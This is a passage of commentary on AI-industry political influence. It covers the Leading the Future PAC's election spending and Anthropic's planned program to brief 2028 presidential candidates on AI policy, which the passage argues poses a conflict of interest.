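Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, enough to start another campaign but far less than its founders announced in 2025. Its general election spending rose from $7.4 million on October 26 to about $10 million by the end, though it still kept most of its money out of close races. In These Times is therefore only partly right in saying that the group pulled back weeks before the election because it feared its support would hurt candidates.

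Anthropic's program to advise 2028 presidential candidates involves more direct contact with them. According to Forlini, the person hired to run it will study the likely candidates in both parties, offer them and their advisers AI policy education "on equal terms," and prepare Anthropic's executives to meet them. The job also includes planning for the party platforms, the conventions and the transition to a new administration.

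Bruce Freed, who leads the nonpartisan Center for Political Accountability, told Forlini that companies often have contacts in presidential campaigns, but that he had not seen such a formal program. He saw it as an attempt to shape or stave off regulation. Katie Harbath, the former Facebook official, saw it as the start of a relationship with whoever becomes president in 2029.

"Shape" is a fair description of Anthropic's program, but "stave off" is a poor one for the program as a whole because the company publicly supports stronger rules. A private briefing may influence candidates who have not yet formed a view on AI more easily than millions of dollars in advertising would. In that briefing, they would hear the case for regulation from a company that the rules would govern and that was preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a conflict of interest, even if the company offers both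 parties the same briefing.

The team behind the program will also run Anthropic's political funding. If AnthroPAC keeps its multicandidate status, it can use the higher contribution limit throughout the 2028 primaries.
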